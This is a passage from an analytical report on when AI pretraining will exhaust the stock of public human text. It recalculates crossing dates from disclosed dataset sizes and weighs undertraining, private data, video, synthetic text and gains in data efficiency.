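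Limited computing power explains part of the slowdown, because most developers that publish dataset sizes have far less of it than the leading companies. Some have also improved their models without pretraining on more text. DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai reused the pretrained GLM-5.2 model and changed only the training that followed. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%.

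Datasets are still growing, however. DeepSeek's more than doubled between V3 and V4-Pro, a rate of about 1.7 times a year, because active parameters rose from 37 to 49 billion and tokens per active parameter rose from 400 to 670. The long fall in active parameters that kept datasets near 15 trillion tokens seems to be over. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives 104 billion active parameters for Moonshot AI's latest model, three times as many as Kimi K2 had. At K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, Kimi K3 would have needed 50 trillion tokens, a new record. This figure is only an illustration, because Moonshot AI changed the ratio for K3 and did not release the training data.

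### What the closed laboratories may have used

The companies with the largest training runs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, do not publish dataset sizes. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because the forecast is about the largest dataset in any run. Even some developers of open-weight models keep the number secret. Epoch AI's data lists no dataset size from Mistral for Mistral Large 2. Its figure of 29 trillion tokens, which would have been a record in July 2024, is what C = 6ND gives for Epoch AI's own estimate of the computation. Tramel marks the dataset size as undisclosed.

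The same formula gives a very wide range of dataset sizes for Grok 4, whose training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The next table shows how many trillions of tokens it would have needed at three ratios.

| Assumed tokens per active parameter | If all computation was pretraining | If half was |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 41 | 29 |
| 200 (top of Microsoft AI's optimal range) | 129 | 91 |
| 670 (as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 237 | 167 |

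At the lowest ratio, Grok 4 would have used no more text than open-weight models, and at the highest, between half and three quarters of the effective stock in 2025. The highest ratio (bottom row) is the least likely, because large runs have usually been less overtrained than small ones.

OpenAI's published figures for gpt-oss-120b allow a rough estimate of how much data it was trained on. The open-weight model, released in August 2025, has 5.1 billion active parameters, and OpenAI reported that training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic, or half as much with 16-bit. Dividing by six times the number of active parameters gives 100 to 200 trillion tokens. Small sparse models often use chips less efficiently, and at 20% of peak speed the range falls to 50 to 100 trillion.

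Even the low end of the estimate exceeds every published total. OpenAI may have had less human text than that, because the run may have included many repeated passes and a lot of synthetic text. Some of the chip-hours may also have gone to later training. But the estimate suggests that the largest disclosed datasets are a poor guide to what a leading company uses, and that a small model has already been overtrained a hundredfold.

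The quality of open models is weak evidence in the other direction. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If closed developers were training on five or ten times as much useful text, the gap might be larger. The comparison is indirect, though, because open developers can train on the outputs of closed models, and post-training can make up for weaker pretraining.

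### A new crossing date

The table below is a new calculation of the crossing date from the newest disclosed datasets. It uses the same stock as before, 300 trillion tokens in April 2024, growing by 5% a year. The slower growth rates in the third and fourth rows are the average rates from Llama 3 to the model in each row. The last row assumes that a closed laboratory is now training on 100 trillion tokens.

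| Starting point | Dataset growth, OOM a year | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 45 trillion, July 2026 | 0.38 | end of 2028 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 33 trillion, June 2026 | 0.38 | spring 2029 |
| Inkling, 45 trillion, July 2026 | 0.21 | early 2031 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 33 trillion, June 2026 | 0.16 | late 2033 |
| Closed laboratory, 100 trillion, December 2026 | 0.38 | mid-2028 |

The stock of public human text in July 2026 is about 335 trillion tokens, 7.4 times the size of Inkling's training dataset, a gap of 0.87 orders of magnitude (OOM). At the historical rate, the gap closes by 0.36 OOM a year, so training would use the whole stock 2.4 years after that date. At the rate since Llama 3, the gap closes by 0.19 OOM a year, so this would take 4.5 years.

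Restarting the old growth trend from today's disclosed datasets moves the date of full use from late 2027 to about the start of 2029. The dates in the Inkling rows are too early because the calculation treats images, audio and video as text. Changing the growth rate matters more than changing the starting point, since a developer whose datasets keep growing at the recent disclosed rate would not reach full use until the early 2030s.

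The slow rates probably describe developers with limited computing power better than they describe the companies likely to be first to train on all public human text. Those companies have had far more computing power, and the estimate for gpt-oss-120b makes a starting point of 100 trillion tokens plausible. A forecast that the first such training run will happen in 2028 or 2029 is therefore still reasonable, but it now depends on datasets that nobody outside those companies has seen. The disclosed figures alone would support a later date.

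### Statements that text has run out

Several prominent researchers have said that training data is running out, but they do not all mean the same thing. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet, so the supply of new text cannot keep up. The forecast also assumes this, with the supply of text growing by at most 10% a year. Developers had not yet used all the text, however. The largest disclosed dataset at the time was 18 trillion tokens, and several developers have since used much larger ones.

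In a company video in April 2025, OpenAI researchers who had worked on GPT-4.5 said that OpenAI had mostly been limited by computation up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 it had become limited by data in some respects. They said that computation was growing faster than suitable data, and that learning more from the same data had become a more valuable line of research. They gave no token count, and OpenAI could have been short of suitable data while a large amount of ordinary web text was still unused.

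Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the increasingly limited supply of high-quality human data as a reason to learn more from each token. A year later, Microsoft AI and DeepSeek each assembled more than 30 trillion tokens, so a well-funded developer could still find about twice as much text as Moonshot AI had used. Neither company's report establishes how the additional text compared in quality.

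In July 2026, the AI researcher Will DePue (willdepue, *A Stargate for Data*) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text. He also argued that the internet produces too little new high-quality text, and that developers will soon reach the limits of public data for pretraining. His estimate matches the central estimate of Villalobos and colleagues and is probably not independent of it. That much text would run out soon only if the leading companies were using far more of it than anyone has disclosed, or if their datasets grew very quickly.

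The case for a shortage of good text is stronger. DePue observes that models are usually weakest in fields with little coverage on the public web, such as accounting and legal advice, where most of the data is private. DePue also estimates that AI developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data. Much of this pays for expert work and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which more web pages would not replace.

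## Whether full use would stop progress

Using all public human text would limit developers only if they kept training in the same way. Many people therefore object that the date hardly matters, because developers would change their methods. Villalobos and colleagues largely accept this objection, but they doubt that training on public human text alone can continue for another decade. Each alternative has its own drawbacks and limits.

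### Larger models on the same text

The simplest response is to keep the dataset fixed and put all additional computation into parameters, which makes the model undertrained. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but would need two to three orders of magnitude more computation. They expect this to sustain progress for three to six years, at a falling rate.

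The gain levels off because, with D fixed, a larger model reduces only the first term in the loss formula, A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters. Its first term is 0.0126 and its second is 0.0106. Adding parameters can shrink the first term almost to zero, so undertraining can remove at most 54% of this model's reducible loss.

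The table below shows new calculations with the same constants. The last column gives the increase in computation that would produce the same loss if text were unlimited.

| Increase in computation | Parameters, trillion | Tokens per parameter | Reducible loss | Equivalent increase with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 20 | 0.0232 | – |
| 10 times | 150 | 2 | 0.0162 | 7 times |
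| 100 times | 1,500 | 0.2 | 0.0131 | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.0117 | 46 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.0106 | about 80 times |

The first tenfold increase in computation loses little and leaves the model with slightly more tokens per parameter than GPT-3 had. The next tenfold increase is worth only a factor of 3.3, and the one after that less than 2. If computation grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years and a thousandfold increase takes 4.3. If chip supply limits growth to 2.5-fold a year, those increases take 5 and 7.5 years.

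These figures treat all 300 trillion tokens as fresh text, but the effective stock includes repeated passes over about 100 trillion unique tokens. Very large models overfit repeated text more easily. Kim and colleagues showed that strong weight decay controls this overfitting, but only in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Running costs are a more immediate problem. A dense model with ten times as many parameters costs ten times as much to run, both when serving customers and during reinforcement learning. A mixture-of-experts design could reduce this cost by adding parameters that most tokens don't use, but the loss formula was fitted to dense models, so it doesn't show how much those parameters would help.

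### How scarcity would change overtraining

Undertraining is the reverse of overtraining, so a shortage of text should change the overtraining factor that the forecast assumes. Suppose a developer overtrains fivefold and reaches 300 trillion tokens with a model of 3 trillion parameters. Its training computation then grows fivefold. With unlimited text, it could keep the same overtraining factor by training 6.7 trillion parameters on 671 trillion tokens, for a loss of 0.0245. With the text fixed, it would train 15 trillion parameters on the same 300 trillion tokens, for a loss of 0.0232.

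The shortage leads to a better model in this example because the developer has only returned to the compute-optimal ratio, but the model costs 2.2 times as much to run. The earlier dates for overtrained models therefore mark when the scarcity of text starts to make models more expensive to serve. Scarcity starts to limit their quality only around the compute-optimal date.

Developers would probably lower k before they reached the limit, so their datasets would grow more slowly and full use would come later than in a forecast that assumes constant overtraining.

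### Private text and paid writing

People write far more text in private than they publish on the open web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram together hold roughly a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps together hold about as many. Adding both to a high estimate of the public web, also about a quadrillion tokens, would triple the stock and delay a shortage by about a year and a half.

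The estimate for closed platforms is rough. If Facebook has 3 billion users who each write one post and five comments a month, its stock is about 100 trillion tokens. Dividing by Facebook's 3.6% share of web traffic gives about 3,000 trillion for all platforms. The same method gives only 140 trillion when it starts from Reddit. The geometric mean of the results for four platforms is 760 trillion.

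The estimate for messages appears to contain a conversion error. Villalobos and colleagues count an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it would be about 7 tokens. With that correction, Meta's apps would carry about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of 165 trillion.

Developers could use only a small part of this text. Villalobos and colleagues write that training on it would gravely violate users' privacy and probably face legal challenges, and they warn that a model could expose sensitive information. They also expect social media posts to be lower in quality than web pages. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so even Meta cannot read them.

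Rival companies also control different parts of the stock, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. Meta could use the 100 trillion tokens on Facebook, but only 10 to 40 trillion would remain if 10% to 40% passed a quality filter, as on the web. Adding those to 100 trillion usable tokens from the web would delay full use by at most about five months.

Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or about 88 trillion tokens, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If wages totaled $300 billion, each million tokens would cost about $3,400. That price could be reasonable for expert work in a field with little public text, but not for general pretraining.

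### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues compare other media with text by estimating how many text tokens would hold the same amount of useful information. An image is worth at least three tokens. Image-processing programs often use hundreds per image, but much of that is probably redundant. The researchers settle on about 30 tokens per image, which makes ten years of photographs equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens.

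For video, they start with YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. They count each second as one image, multiply by ten years and divide by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. Their published total of 1,350 trillion tokens matches 10 tokens per second rather than the 30 they describe, which would give about 4,000 trillion. They also note that most of the useful information in a video may be in the speech, which contains at most four or five tokens per second. At four, the total would be about 540 trillion.

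Data from closed platforms, messages, images and video would not postpone a shortage for long. Adding the published figures for these sources to the median estimate for the web gives about 3,900 trillion tokens, 7.7 times the web alone. At the baseline rate, that would delay full use by only two and a half years, even if developers could obtain all of it and a token of video taught a model as much as a token of text.

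The supply of future video is less limited. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all recorded continuously for a year, they would produce more than 1,000 times as much video as is now on the web. Astronomy and genomics already generate data equivalent to about 10¹⁸ tokens. Villalobos and colleagues warn that these scientific data are noisy and highly redundant, and that nobody knows how much they would help a language model. Developers train models on images and text together, and some experiments have found that the two reinforce each other, but these experiments don't show how much text an image can replace.

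### Synthetic text and model collapse

Language models can generate text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But models trained on such text may gradually get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

Text sampled from a language model only approximates human writing and contains too few of the rarest facts and expressions. A second model trained only on that text learns an even narrower range, because its training data lacks whatever the first model left out. After several rounds, the output becomes repetitive and unrealistic. According to the research that Villalobos and colleagues reviewed in 2024, repeated training on synthetic text can bring diminishing or negative returns, but using more varied data or mixing in human text reduces the damage.

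Developers typically use synthetic text in a less risky way, by having a model rewrite human documents and training on the results together with ordinary text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 models. With larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text, and textbook-style text written by a model gave a notably higher loss in many subject areas.

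The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. At that share, 100 trillion tokens of human text would support a dataset of about 143 trillion, which by token count would delay full use by only five months. The speed-up suggests a much larger benefit, but the researchers measured it using small models and a single round of synthetic text. It doesn't show that the same mixture would make hundreds of trillions of tokens as useful as 5 to 10 times as many.

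In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI compared training on repeated text with training on rephrased text. A model trained for ten passes over the original text answered 23.8% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Ten passes over one rephrased version gave 27.4%, and a single pass over ten different rephrasings gave 28.9%. Rephrasing can therefore help a model learn more from each human document, but it adds little information beyond what the document and the rewriting model already contained.

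Several released models, including K2-Horizon, used far more synthetic text than these small tests did. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia applied five prompts to decent but not top-quality web pages and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. Large amounts of synthetic text therefore need not cause collapse, but the developers did not train comparable models on the same amount of fresh human text. Microsoft AI excluded synthetic text from pretraining, which suggests that developers still disagree about its value.

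Generating synthetic text is easier than ensuring its quality. Producing 100 trillion tokens with a model that has 3 billion active parameters takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute the forecast run would need. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the results and discard mistakes, but no such check exists for most other writing.

### Learning more from each token

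Better training methods can lower the limit that undertraining runs into. *Algorithmic progress in language models* represents them as growth in effective data. In a simplified form, the data term of the loss formula becomes

B/(D·e^(γt))ᵇ

where t is the number of years and γ is the rate of improvement. The loss can then keep falling even if D is fixed, because each token is worth more every year.

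Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.8. They do not know how much of that reduction comes from using less data, but suggest that data efficiency could improve fast enough to make up for a shortage of text.

Whether full use would stop progress depends on how much of the gain from better methods comes from better use of text. If the gain is split evenly between parameters and data, better methods raise the value of text by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. When computation grows fivefold a year, compute-optimal training needs 0.35 orders of magnitude more text each year, so better methods would meet a little more than half of that need. They would meet all of it if the whole gain came from better use of text.

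Patel and Han measured slower progress in their small experiments, where improvements in text collections and model designs together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year. They expect the true gain to be larger because some methods help only at greater scale. Most of the collections were different selections from the same Common Crawl archive, and they point out that selecting better text from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. Heavy filtering also leaves less unique text, so a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times.

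### The 2026 record of pretraining loss

The newest evidence on pretraining comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of how well its base models predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct token in a test document. A lower value means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation step by step.

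Cotra and Denain got their figure of a sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these measurements. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, the typical probability a model gives the correct token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to the curve that Kaplan published in response.

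These measurements show that OpenAI's pretraining was still improving in 2026, which is strong evidence that a shortage of text had not already stopped it. The implications for the forecast depend on the cause of the improvement, which outsiders don't know. OpenAI would be closer to full use if it had trained on several times as much human text, but full use would matter less if it had achieved the same result with an unchanged dataset. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effects of scale and efficiency.

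The earlier flat period is just as hard to interpret. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the score changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI was relying on reinforcement learning for much of that time, so the flat score may not mean that data had run short.

The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration was mostly a recovery. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from about March 2026 combined the research progress of those years. The company could then quickly use computing power it had been unable to use well. If this is right, the sevenfold difference exaggerates the underlying change. The two fitted rates imply an average fall of 0.04 to 0.05 a year since 2022, about twice the earlier rate. The newest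 rate may not last once OpenAI has caught up.

The measurements could also be misleading. The test uses only OpenAI's own code, and the sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not account for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, which could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer change came too early to explain the acceleration in 2026.

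Pachocki proposed using loss to set shared safety limits on model development. Lorica describes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods. A shortage of text would create similar incentives, so progress in AI could continue even if pretraining slowed.

### Why some still expect data to be a limit

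Patel and Han see synthetic text as the crucial uncertainty. Better data drove most of the pretraining progress in their tests, and they expect those gains to stall if synthetic text can't expand the supply of useful text by much. They stress that they have no particular reason to think this will happen.

DePue is more confident that a shortage of data will hold developers back. He does not expect reinforcement learning to solve the problem, because it requires difficult tasks with answers that a program or person can grade, and he thinks developers are quickly running out of these too. He also doubts that anyone can count on a breakthrough in data efficiency, because such progress is slow and unpredictable.

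His strongest argument is that a more efficient model can learn more from what people have published but cannot learn a company's undocumented procedures. Undertraining and rephrasing cannot supply this missing information either. This kind of shortage already affects some fields, so the date when training uses all public text is of little use for predicting when the shortage will begin or end.

DePue expects developers to license private archives, scan books and hire experts, and to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, up from about $7 billion now. Money may not be enough to get the most valuable records. One reader of his essay replied that companies would refuse to share knowledge that gives them a competitive advantage, and suggested that models instead learn on the job, inside each company, without passing anything back to the developer. A model could then use private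 knowledge without adding it to any pretraining dataset.
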